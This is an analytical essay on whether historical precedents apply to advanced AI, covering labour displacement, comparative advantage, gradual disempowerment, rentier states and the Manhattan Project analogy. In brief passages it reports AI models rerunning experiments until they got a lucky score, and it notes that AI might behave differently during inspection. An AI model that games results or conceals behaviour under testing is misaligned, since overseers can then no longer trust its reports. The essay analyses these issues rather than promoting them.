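Much of the difference comes from how easily results can be checked. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof with little computation, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. It can also train on such problems, because each attempt can be clearly marked right or wrong. Researchers have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works, and a small gain may be luck. Mathematicians had also already stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely, whereas a researcher looking for a better training method has to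 decide which question is worth the computing time.

For these reasons, the proofs do not show that AI can take over AI research. Epoch AI's test doesn't rule it out either, since it covered only one invention, which people had written up because it succeeded. Many human teams with the same budget would also have failed to match that invention. AI can speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people choose the direction, which is the kind of help METR found at Anthropic.

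Some parts of AI research are also as easy to check as a proof. Whitfill and Wu cite Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which found algorithmic improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. For parts that are harder to check, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. METR nevertheless rated the best recent models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

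## Which historical lessons depend on human labour being needed?

Machines have replaced workers for more than two centuries without causing permanent mass unemployment. Over the same period, ordinary people in many countries won higher wages, public schools and the vote. These facts are reassuring about AI only if the reasons for them still apply. One important reason was that employers, armies and governments needed people, and advanced AI could end that need.

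Displaced workers usually found other jobs because the new machines could not do every task. When dial telephones replaced switchboard operators, young women went to work in offices and restaurants, doing jobs that a mechanical switch could not do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that workers' pay has stayed at around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. But they argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, whereas AI may compete with people in nearly all mental work. In that case, new industries would still create tasks, but firms could give those to AI too.

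### Soldiers, taxpayers and voters

Governments have needed people as soldiers and taxpayers too. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects for the men and money to fight wars, and that political rights came partly from those bargains. Kulveit and colleagues use Tilly's argument to explain why states invested in schools and extended the vote.

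The timing of some reforms fits this account. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one gun, one vote", and Sweden gave most men the vote in 1909, eight years after it introduced conscription. Before the First World War, about 60 per cent of British men could vote. In 1918 Parliament extended the vote to nearly all men over 21, to servicemen from age 19, and to women over 30 who met a property qualification. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

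Other cases fit this pattern badly. Japan introduced conscription in 1873 but did not let all men vote until 1925. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a major war. Many of the British women who had made shells during the First World War were under 30, so the 1918 reform did not give them the vote. The historian Martin Pugh has also argued that campaigners had largely won the case for women's suffrage before the war began. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson think that ruling elites extended the vote mainly to prevent revolution. The threat of revolution would give people leverage even if the army did not need them, but a revolution is much more likely to succeed when soldiers might refuse to suppress it.

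Technology has already reduced the need for soldiers. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They concluded in 2014 that railways had made mass armies possible, and that accurate long-range weapons later made them less useful. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither country took the vote away from anyone as a result. The need for soldiers may therefore help people win rights without being necessary to keep them. But both governments still needed workers and taxpayers, and we don't know whether people would have kept their rights otherwise.

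### When a strike stops production

Workers can also gain leverage by withholding their labour. In April 1919, telephone operators in New England went on strike, shut down most of the region's service and won a pay rise within a week. When about 350,000 telephone workers struck across the United States in 1947, most telephones had dials, so people could still make local calls. After about a month, most of the strikers settled for much less than they had asked for. The public had also become less friendly to unions, so automation was probably not the only reason for the different result.

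The political theorist Timothy Mitchell made a similar argument about energy in *Carbon Democracy* (2011). Coal needed many miners and railway workers, who could cut off a country's energy supply and used this to win political rights. Oil flowed through pipelines and needed far fewer workers, which weakened their political leverage. But a small workforce can still be powerful if nobody can replace it. In late 1978, striking Iranian oil workers cut the country's output from nearly 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, which helped to bring down the Shah.

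A strike's force depends more on whether production can continue without the strikers than on how many strikers there are. If AI could do almost every job, the few people it could not replace might be able to bargain for a great deal, but they would have no obligation to bargain for everyone else.

### The rise and fall of the working horse

Horses are the clearest case of workers that machines made almost entirely unnecessary. For most of the industrial age, though, new technology increased demand for them. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that a horse towing a canal boat could move about 50 times as much weight as one pulling a cart. People expected canals to reduce the need for horses, but cheap transport led to much more traffic. Railways then destroyed the long-distance coach trade. The number of coaches running daily between Liverpool and Manchester fell from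 29 in early 1830 to one in 1833. But passengers and goods still needed horses to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

The internal combustion engine could do nearly all the work that horses still did. The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen to less than 2 million by 1924, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. The American decline began later. The table below uses US Department of Agriculture figures compiled in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959).

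| Year | Horses and mules on American farms |
|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million |
| 1930 | 19.1 million |
| 1940 | 14.5 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million |
| 1958 | 3.3 million |

In 1940 there was still only one tractor for every four farms. A 1943 study in the American South found that replacing mules with a tractor could halve the operating cost per acre of some jobs. In 1956 about a third of farms still used work animals, but two-thirds of those used them on fewer than ten days a year.

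Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, thought human workers might be replaced as horses had been. His *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) used the replacement of horses by tractors as an example. In a 1983 article quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he pointed out that a farmer could not put off buying a tractor by feeding his horses less. He added that getting rid of the horses caused no political trouble, "since horses don't vote".

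Leontief wrongly expected unemployment to keep rising. American unemployment was above 10 per cent when he was writing, but Conversable Economist notes that it has fallen to 5.5 per cent or less several times since. This counts against his timing more than his comparison of workers to horses. People wrongly predicted the end of the working horse for decades before the tractor arrived, and each mistake could have seemed like proof that horses were safe. The history of horses doesn't show that AI will replace human workers, but it does show that a long record of surviving new machines doesn't guarantee surviving the next one.

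People also differ from horses in ways that could protect people from the same fate. People can learn a much wider range of work. Farmers decided how many horses to breed, whereas employers do not decide how many children people have. Farmers also sold unwanted animals for meat. According to Csorba, slaughterhouses took 6 per cent of the horses and mules that left American farms in 1940 and 49 per cent in 1956. People have legal rights that prevent such treatment, and they can vote for governments that will support them when they have no work.

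People can also own the machines. Leontief described a prosperous farming family in Iowa that once worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses. Fifty years later, its members worked much less, and their hours, valued at the going rate, earned them no more in wages, but they lived far better because they owned the farm's machinery. Conversable Economist objects that this family was lucky. Farming's share of American workers had fallen from 25–30 per cent to 2–3 per cent, so most of the family's neighbours had left the land.

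Owning capital would protect people from AI only if they owned enough of it. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own around nine-tenths of all shares. Most people would therefore have to rely on whatever wages they could still earn, or use their votes to get an income from AI.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists reject the comparison with horses because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can produce more by specialising and trading even if one of them is better at everything. *AGI will not make labor worthless* applies this principle to AI. A skilled professional who works on an assembly line can't teach at a university at the same time, so it makes sense to leave the assembly line to someone else. Likewise, an AI system working on one task has less time for others.

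*Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows why this did not save the horse. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If the horse ploughs an acre that the tractor would have ploughed, the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles.

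What the horse's work is worth depends on the price of haulage. With invented prices:

at 20 cents a ton-mile, 10 × $0.20 = $2.00 a day

at 5 cents a ton-mile, 10 × $0.05 = $0.50 a day.

A horse that costs $1 a day to keep is worth keeping only if its work brings in at least $1 a day. Its comparative advantage can be the same whether or not it does.

The same reasoning applies to a person's wage. Suppose that the work a person does best, relative to AI, is answering customers' questions. The person can answer 10 a day and an AI system can answer 200. If the system costs $100 a day to rent, no employer who can choose between them will pay the person more than:

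10 ÷ 200 × $100 = $5 a day.

The person can still find work at $5, and both sides gain compared with not trading, but almost nobody in a rich country could live on that wage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the general point that we can use comparative advantage to work out who should do which task to produce the most, but not whether anyone can live on the pay.

Defenders of comparative advantage can reasonably reply that AI systems might be scarce. If the system in this example could earn $4,000 a day doing research, the person's time would be worth up to $200 a day, because it would free the system to do that research. The dispute therefore depends on whether companies will keep building AI systems until their price falls close to the cost of running them. Companies can copy the software freely, so the limit is how fast they can add chips, robots and electricity.

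In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett uses a standard economic model to examine what would happen if AI could do every job. In the model, output depends on labour, capital and technology, and each extra worker adds less if the other inputs stay the same. Such AI would be like a huge increase in the number of workers. The table below shows the result of multiplying the workforce by ten, assuming that labour receives 60 per cent of income, capital 30 per cent and land 10 per cent.

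| What else changes | Wage, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| Ten times as much capital | 79% |
| Ten times as much capital, and technology twice as productive | 159% |

Even with ten times as much capital, wages fall because the amount of land is fixed. Better technology can more than make up for this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. But he expects progress to slow eventually as it approaches physical limits, while AI systems go on competing with people for land and energy. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below the cost of survival within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These probabilities don't come from the model, and they also depend on how likely he thinks such AI is.

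*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) likewise finds that income from labour can survive even as the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero, if capital grows fast enough or technology makes the remaining human work productive enough. In a model cited by Kulveit and colleagues, however, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do everything. If that model is right, good wages early in automation would be weak evidence about later wages.

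Cheaper goods would help people live on lower wages, but cheaper hay did not stop tractors from replacing horses. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930 as tractors spread. In the comments on the essay about horses, its author suggests that shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not become cheaper in the same way. For people, housing might be the cost that stays high, since AI cannot make more land.

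### Gradual disempowerment

Low wages would matter less if people could vote themselves a share of what AI produces, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could keep the power to do so. They argue that societies serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies, cultures and governments cannot work without them. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has been true of every society so far.

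In this argument, firms and governments replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better, and those that refuse lose out to rivals that switch, much as in Dafoe's account of military and economic competition. This does not require a sudden leap in AI or a plan by AI systems to seize power. Governments then get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so they have less reason to educate people or keep them healthy. Automating the police and army leaves fewer people in them who could refuse an order or join a coup. Elections might continue, but governments could ignore voters with less risk.

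Each loss of influence could make the others worse. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to lobby for weaker rules and change public opinion. Redistribution solves one part of the problem but worsens another, because it leaves people dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people are rich but have little say over the future, from an extreme one, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

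Their main historical comparison is with "rentier states", which live on income from resources such as oil. In 1987 the economists Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani argued that a government with oil money does not need to tax its citizens much, so it does not need to bargain with them. Citizens of Qatar have high incomes and generous public services but little power over their rulers. In Equatorial Guinea, most people stayed poor after the country became a major oil producer in the 1990s. Losing leverage therefore does not always make people poor, but it leaves their living standards up to their rulers.

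Political scientists disagree about how much oil weakens democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own earlier history and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil revenue away from foreign companies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal.

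Comparing AI with oil states could overstate or understate the risk. Many of the countries leading in AI are democracies, like Norway and unlike Qatar. But even oil states need soldiers, officials and oil workers, as the Iranian strike of 1978 showed, and advanced AI could reduce that need too. Norway's example offers only limited reassurance, because its government still depends on people's work and collects a lot of tax from their wages.

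### Would people resist?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks these scenarios treat people as far too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe many processes that would speed up the loss of human influence and almost none that would slow it. People organise when a technology threatens them, as the Luddites and the farm labourers of 1830 did. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI, and won some protections. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

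Jedlička also expects the effects to vary between countries, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese government controls companies more tightly. People may react long before AI can replace them. If enough of them expect to be replaced, they could force governments to change course, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička calls such a break in social behaviour a "social singularity".

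Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 2025. They asked whether people would notice what was happening and stop it, and answered that AI could help governments predict and shut down protests. Jedlička fairly complains that they give open conflict little attention, and they offer no evidence that such systems could stop a large revolt.

But Jedlička's historical examples have a similar weakness, because the people in them still had labour that others needed. The writers could hold out for 148 days because the studios could not get the scripts they wanted without them. AI that wrote equally good scripts would have made their strike much weaker. The Luddites lost even though their employers still needed workers, because the government was willing to send troops. Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had only brief effects, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the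 people it was aimed at.

The critique is therefore most convincing about timing. People could secure legal rights, or a share in the ownership of AI, while they still have the leverage to do so. Norway similarly had its institutions in place before it found oil. This would be difficult because people would have to act before most of the harm was visible, and perhaps while their wages were still rising.

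### Machines that pursue goals

AI may also differ from earlier technology in how much control people have over what it does. The tractor replaced the horse, but a farmer still drove it. An AI agent is a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal, and it may choose steps that nobody intended. In Epoch AI's test of AI research, for example, both models reran experiments until they got a lucky score.

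*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that earlier inventions mostly amplified the power of existing actors, as the printing press did for writers and electricity did for industry. It argues that some AI systems have become actors themselves, alongside people, companies and governments. This claim is about what the systems do and doesn't imply that they are conscious. Some of the paper's examples are weak. Software that screens job applicants or approves loans can have large effects, but it applies a procedure that a company has chosen. An agent that plans and carries out a long task with little supervision is a better example.

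The precedents for giving power to something that has its own goals involve people and organisations, not machines. The medieval rulers of Egypt bought enslaved soldiers, called Mamluks, partly because they had no ties to the local population. In 1250 the Mamluks overthrew the ruling dynasty, and they governed Egypt until 1517. England chartered the East India Company to trade in 1600. It came to rule much of India, and Parliament spent decades trying to control it before the British government took over in 1858. The Mamluks and the Company's directors wanted wealth and power, as people often do, and we can't assume that AI systems would want the same things. But both cases show that someone who gives a difficult job to a capable agent may later struggle to take it back.

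If AI systems pursue goals that their owners did not choose, some historical lessons become less reliable. Leontief's Iowa family gained from its machinery because the machinery did what the family wanted, so owning AI would protect people only if they could also control it. Nuclear inspectors can count uranium because it does not react to being inspected, but an AI system might behave differently during a test. White's remark that a new device merely opens a door also assumes that only people decide whether to use the device.

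Competition might also work differently. Rivals had to copy better guns because the guns made an army stronger. An army that relied on AI it could not control might become weaker, so a government that understood this would have a reason to delay adopting such AI. That would ease the pressure Dafoe describes, but only if leaders recognised the danger before they handed much of their power to AI.

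## How can a historical comparison with AI be tested?

Historical comparisons can lead us to expect that AI will replace workers as tractors replaced horses, spread as slowly as the electric motor, or prove as dangerous as the atomic bomb. Each comparison starts from a real similarity, so people who disagree about AI can all find a precedent that seems to support them. To choose between precedents, we need to know what makes one relevant.

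### Why similarity proves little

To argue by analogy is to conclude that two things known to be alike in some ways are also alike in another. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like the earth, orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in some cases have moons. He thought it reasonable to suppose that they had living inhabitants too.

John Stuart Mill later held that every resemblance makes such a conclusion a little more probable, unless we know the resemblance to be irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why adding up resemblances doesn't work. Having the same colour is logically much like having the same length, because in both cases, if one thing matches a second and the second matches a third, the first matches the third. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would expect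 lines of the same length to do so.

A closer match can even make an argument weaker. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is some reason to think that Mars could support simple life. Mars is frozen now but was warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica, but ancient Mars was more likely to support life because cold makes survival harder.

In 2010, the philosopher Paul Bartha proposed two conditions for a good analogy. First, the shared features must be clearly connected to the result in the familiar case. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would break it. Reid's argument does badly by this standard. Sunlight helps explain why there is life on Earth, but having a moon may have little to do with it.

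A reliable connection between features can support a prediction even if nobody knows what causes it. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Metal points attracted the electricity, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too. He couldn't explain why points attracted electricity, but in the laboratory this property had reliably accompanied the others. He called for an experiment, and experimenters in France confirmed the prediction in 1752.

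### Likenesses, differences and Alexander's question

Politicians rarely examine their analogies this carefully. Farnam Street's *Lessons of the Past* (2010) summarises the historian Ernest May's finding that American policymakers tended to use the first precedent that came to mind and ignore how it differed from their own situation. This matters more if, as Khong (1992) argues in *Analogies at War*, leaders use analogies to work out what to do as well as to defend decisions they have already made.

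In their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*, May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt advised officials to list the similarities and differences between the past case and the present one before deciding anything, according to The Field Grade Leader's summary of the book for military planners. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman thought of the aggression that other countries had failed to stop in the 1930s. The comparison gave him a reason to defend South Korea but no guidance on whether to conquer the North. American troops crossed the old border that October, China entered the war, and the fighting lasted until 1953.

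A list does not show which entries matter. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* makes this point about comparing Ukraine with Czechoslovakia in 1938. Anyone who makes the comparison has decided that the differences are unimportant, including that Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons. That judgement may be right, but it needs an argument of the kind Bartha describes.

Neustadt and May also valued a question that Russell Alexander, a public health specialist, asked in 1976. A soldier had died of swine flu, and American officials, thinking of the 1918 pandemic, were considering vaccinating the whole country. Alexander asked what information would change their minds, and nobody answered. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. Officials stopped the programme that December after reports linked the vaccine to a paralysing illness.

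### A procedure for testing a precedent

Bartha's conditions and Alexander's question can be combined into a procedure for testing comparisons with AI:

1. State how the past technology produced the result, in enough detail for someone to dispute it.
2. List the conditions of the lesson, which are the facts about the past case without which the lesson would not hold.
3. Look for cases where those conditions held but the result did not follow. If there are several, either the list is incomplete or the lesson is wrong.
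4. Check whether each condition holds for AI.
5. Derive a prediction with a date and a measure, so that people can agree afterwards on whether it failed.

Looking for cases where the result did not follow guards against studying only technologies that succeeded. Suppose, with invented figures, that investors become excited about 100 technologies and that ten of these go on to transform the economy. Use of nine of the ten grew very fast in the first five years. A historian who studied only those ten might conclude that fast early growth is a reliable sign of a coming transformation. But if use of 45 of the other 90 also grew fast at first, the share of fast-growing technologies that transformed the economy is only:

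9 ÷ (9 + 45) ≈ 17 per cent.

That is not much better than the 10 per cent for all 100. In the mid-1970s, for example, Americans bought millions of citizens' band radios, but most buyers had lost interest within a few years. Historians write far more about the telephone than about these radios.

People can also decide on a conclusion first and then choose a precedent that supports it. Nuclear history makes this easy because it contains so many episodes. People can cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to argue for a national crash programme, or the Non-Proliferation Treaty to argue for restraint. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Some use the early efforts to control the bomb, and others use deterrence, international inspection or the safety rules for power stations.

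To avoid this error, researchers can write down the conditions, then collect every case that meets them before looking at how each one ended. This is hard to do honestly with famous cases because the researchers already know the outcomes.

### Is AI a new Manhattan Project?

In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI, and compared it to the Manhattan Project. People who make this comparison may mean that AI is dangerous, that countries are racing to build it, or that governments should take charge. One testable version is that when a government fears a rival and concentrates money and scientists on one technical goal, it reaches that goal first and controls the result.

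The US Army took over the work on the atomic bomb in 1942. Nobody knew which method of producing the explosive material would work best, so the government built plants for several at once, which no company would have paid for. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people. It tested a bomb in July 1945, about four years before the Soviet Union did.

Several conditions helped. The goal was precise, and physicists had already calculated that a bomb was possible. One government paid for the work and owned the result. The material was hard to make, and no rival was close behind.

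Two of President Nixon's initiatives can be used to test whether government determination is enough. In 1971 he called for curing cancer with the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom. In 1973 he invoked the Manhattan Project again, promising that the country would be able to meet its own energy needs by 1980. Cancer is still a leading cause of death, and the United States imported more oil in 1980 than in 1973. Cancer turned out to be many diseases that scientists did not yet understand, and oil imports depended on the choices of millions of drivers and firms. The conditions for success should therefore include a precise goal and established science.

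The table below compares the conditions with AI.

| Condition | Manhattan Project | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Precise goal | A bomb that explodes | No agreed test for advanced AI |
| Established science | Physicists had calculated that a bomb would work | Developers mostly extrapolate from earlier models |
| One payer and owner | The US government | Several private companies |
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips |
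| Lead over the nearest rival | About four years | A few months at most |

Only the scarce input clearly has a counterpart in AI. The short lead particularly weakens the claim that whoever develops the technology first will control it. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even under equally strict security. The historian Adam Tooze considers ownership and finance the most important difference. His *Financial Times* column (2026), which appeared in Arabic as "AI Is Not the New 'Manhattan Project'", describes the wartime project as a model of state-run industrial policy. AI, by contrast, came from companies that built search engines and advertising systems. They first paid for it from their own cash, but the AI race has since made them dependent on Wall Street.

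The amounts are also very different. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and American GDP between 1943 and 1945 came to about $655 billion:

2 ÷ 655 ≈ 0.3 per cent.

*The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Tooze, 2026) quotes a projection that investment in data centres and related infrastructure will reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.6 per cent of GDP a year, about twelve times the wartime share. *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) reports that more than $3.1 trillion has already gone into American AI, much of it borrowed.

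*Against historic normalization*, a newsletter by Tooze (2026), repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. The contrast with AI is a good reason to expect investors to resist a pause in its development. But a project can be hard to stop even without investors. Nearly all the Manhattan Project's scientists carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945, even though the surrender removed the fear of a German bomb that had started the project. Private finance might also make AI easier to stop in one respect, since investors can lose confidence and withdraw their money without a government decision.

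Tooze's broader objection to historical analogies is that people in uncertain times reach for stories that end well without noticing that the ending is part of the appeal. The Cold War arms race is a comforting precedent because the two sides avoided nuclear war. This may explain why the comparison is popular, but it has no bearing on whether the comparison is accurate. Nor is everyone who makes the comparison looking for comfort. Many of the researchers in Hatz's review turned to nuclear history to find a precedent for catastrophic risk.

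Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on different grounds, arguing that researchers can learn from it even if the two technologies are not very similar. They can borrow concepts, find out what is unlikely to work, and take radical proposals more seriously because governments once considered similar ones. One study in the review combined ideas from nuclear arms races and patent races, and found that investing in safety could increase risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

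This is a fair defence of using nuclear history as a source of ideas. It is less convincing for warnings, because a claim that inspections would fail for AI is also a prediction and needs the same checks as a claim that they would succeed. The review can't show how often the comparison is useful, because Hatz left out works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or make recommendations for AI. An article that rejected the comparison outright would probably not have qualified.

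A dated prediction makes the disagreement about the Manhattan Project easier to settle. The army set up its organisation for the project in August 1942, and the first test came 35 months later. If the Genesis Mission kept to that timetable:

November 2025 + 35 months = October 2028.

By then, the mission should have produced a major AI capability that no company has. If Tooze is right, the most capable models will still belong to companies that rely on private investors. The measure could be who paid for most of the computing used to train the model that scores highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index. On the evidence so far, Tooze's account looks much more likely. A government takeover of the leading companies before that date would count against it, even if the Genesis Mission achieved little.

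### One Gutenberg revolution or six?

The historian Ada Palmer objects to counting each major advance in computing as a separate revolution. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, she recalls people in Silicon Valley asking whether they are so special that they have had six Gutenberg revolutions, ten years apart. Palmer replies that there has been only one, the computer revolution, and that generative AI is part of it, just as newspapers were part of the printing revolution.

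In allAfrica's *Multiple Gutenberg Moments and the Defining Question of Our Age* (2026), the columnist Steven Boykey Sidley instead describes many revolutions happening at once, of which AI is only one, and cites a podcaster's count of twenty. All these counts can fit the same inventions because nobody has said what makes two inventions part of one revolution.

One test of whether two inventions belong to the same revolution is whether they produce their effects in the same way. Generative AI passes this test with earlier computers if its main effect, like theirs, is to make information cheaper to handle, but not if its main effect is to replace human judgement. This test is better than asking whether the later invention depends on the earlier one, which would make electrification part of the steam revolution because most early power stations ran on steam. Historians usually separate the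 two because electric motors and lights did things that steam engines could not.

Even if Palmer is right, the pace the comparison predicts depends heavily on when the computer revolution began. The flood of Reformation pamphlets began about 68 years after Gutenberg set up his press, and the first printed newspaper appeared in Strasbourg in 1605, about 155 years after the press. The table applies the same intervals to computing.

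| Starting point | Equivalent of the pamphlets | Equivalent of the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| First general-purpose electronic computer, 1946 | 2014 | 2101 |
| Microprocessor, 1971 | 2039 | 2126 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 2090 | 2177 |

The most disruptive stage began eight years before ChatGPT if we use the earliest starting date, and is more than sixty years away if we use the latest. Palmer does not give a starting date in the interview. The blogger Paul Graham Raven, in *all iterations of the same one fundamental technological change*, likens Palmer's view to the economist Carlota Perez's theory that technologies arrive in waves of roughly half a century. Perez starts the computing wave in 1971, which would put generative AI near the end of that wave. Even an agreed starting date would not settle the pace, because computing may move faster or slower than printing did.

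Productivity growth is a more useful test. American output per hour grew by about 3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004, when firms were adopting the internet. If generative AI is another stage of similar importance, growth between 2027 and 2032 should not be much faster. A sustained rate of 5 per cent would suggest that AI is a bigger break than Palmer thinks. Palmer complains in the interview that analysts look at the last five years instead of the last twenty, and so might reply that the claim is about how to interpret the past. In that case, forecasters could make very little use of it.

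### Comparison with a diagnostic framework

In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) offer another way to examine claims that AI is the new printing press or the new electricity. They ask where a technology acts, what principle it uses to organise its material, and what mechanism puts that principle into practice. The telegraph, for example, sped up news reporting and changed how people traded commodities, so anyone comparing AI to it should specify which effect they mean.

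Qadri and colleagues then distinguish structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on people's choices. A library catalogue directs readers to a source, whereas a language model produces an answer from statistical patterns in its training data, and readers may never see where the information came from. The researchers consider this loss of sources structural, so they expect that adding citations will not fully repair it.

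Qadri and colleagues' framework describes what a technology does more precisely than the five-step procedure, and it helps policymakers see which effects they could change without redesigning the technology. But it has no step for finding counter-cases or making dated predictions, so mistakes are harder to catch. For example, they treat perfectly identical copies as a structural consequence of printing. Adrian Johns's criticism of Eisenstein suggests that this is wrong, and anyone can check by comparing surviving copies of the same edition.

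Qadri and colleagues accept that people can dispute which features of AI are structural and which are contingent. AI systems may be opaque because of how they work, or because companies have not invested enough in understanding them. A test with a deadline would help here too. Researchers could give some people AI answers with citations and others ordinary search results, then measure how accurately each group traced a claim to its source. If the two groups did equally well by the end of 2028, the loss of sources would look contingent.

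### When there is no close precedent

No machine has ever been able to do most human work, including research, so we have no past case in which to observe the connection between that capability and its results. A historical comparison with advanced AI as a whole therefore cannot meet Bartha's first condition. In *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of Bartha's book, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran notes that people typically use analogies in areas they do not yet understand well enough for stronger arguments.

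Researchers can still study parts of the problem separately, using horses to examine what happens when a machine does nearly all of a worker's jobs, and oil states to examine governments that do not need taxpayers. But in each of those cases, human labour was still essential to the wider world. Oil states, for example, buy their machinery and weapons from countries whose governments do depend on workers. No historical case shows what would happen if every government stopped depending on workers at once.

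An analogy can also show that a possibility deserves investigation without showing how likely it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as different kinds of plausibility, and forecasters need evidence beyond the analogy to get from the first to the second. When an outcome's probability is unknown, how much a society should spend to guard against it depends partly on how bad it would be, which is a question about values as well as history.

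The transition to advanced AI may happen only once, whereas Franklin could set up a metal rod, wait for a storm and try again if he was wrong. A prediction about the transition's final outcome could fail too late for anyone to use the result, so predictions about the next year or two are more useful, even though each tests only part of an argument. For example, researchers could predict whether firms that let AI agents do whole jobs will go on to create new kinds of work for people.
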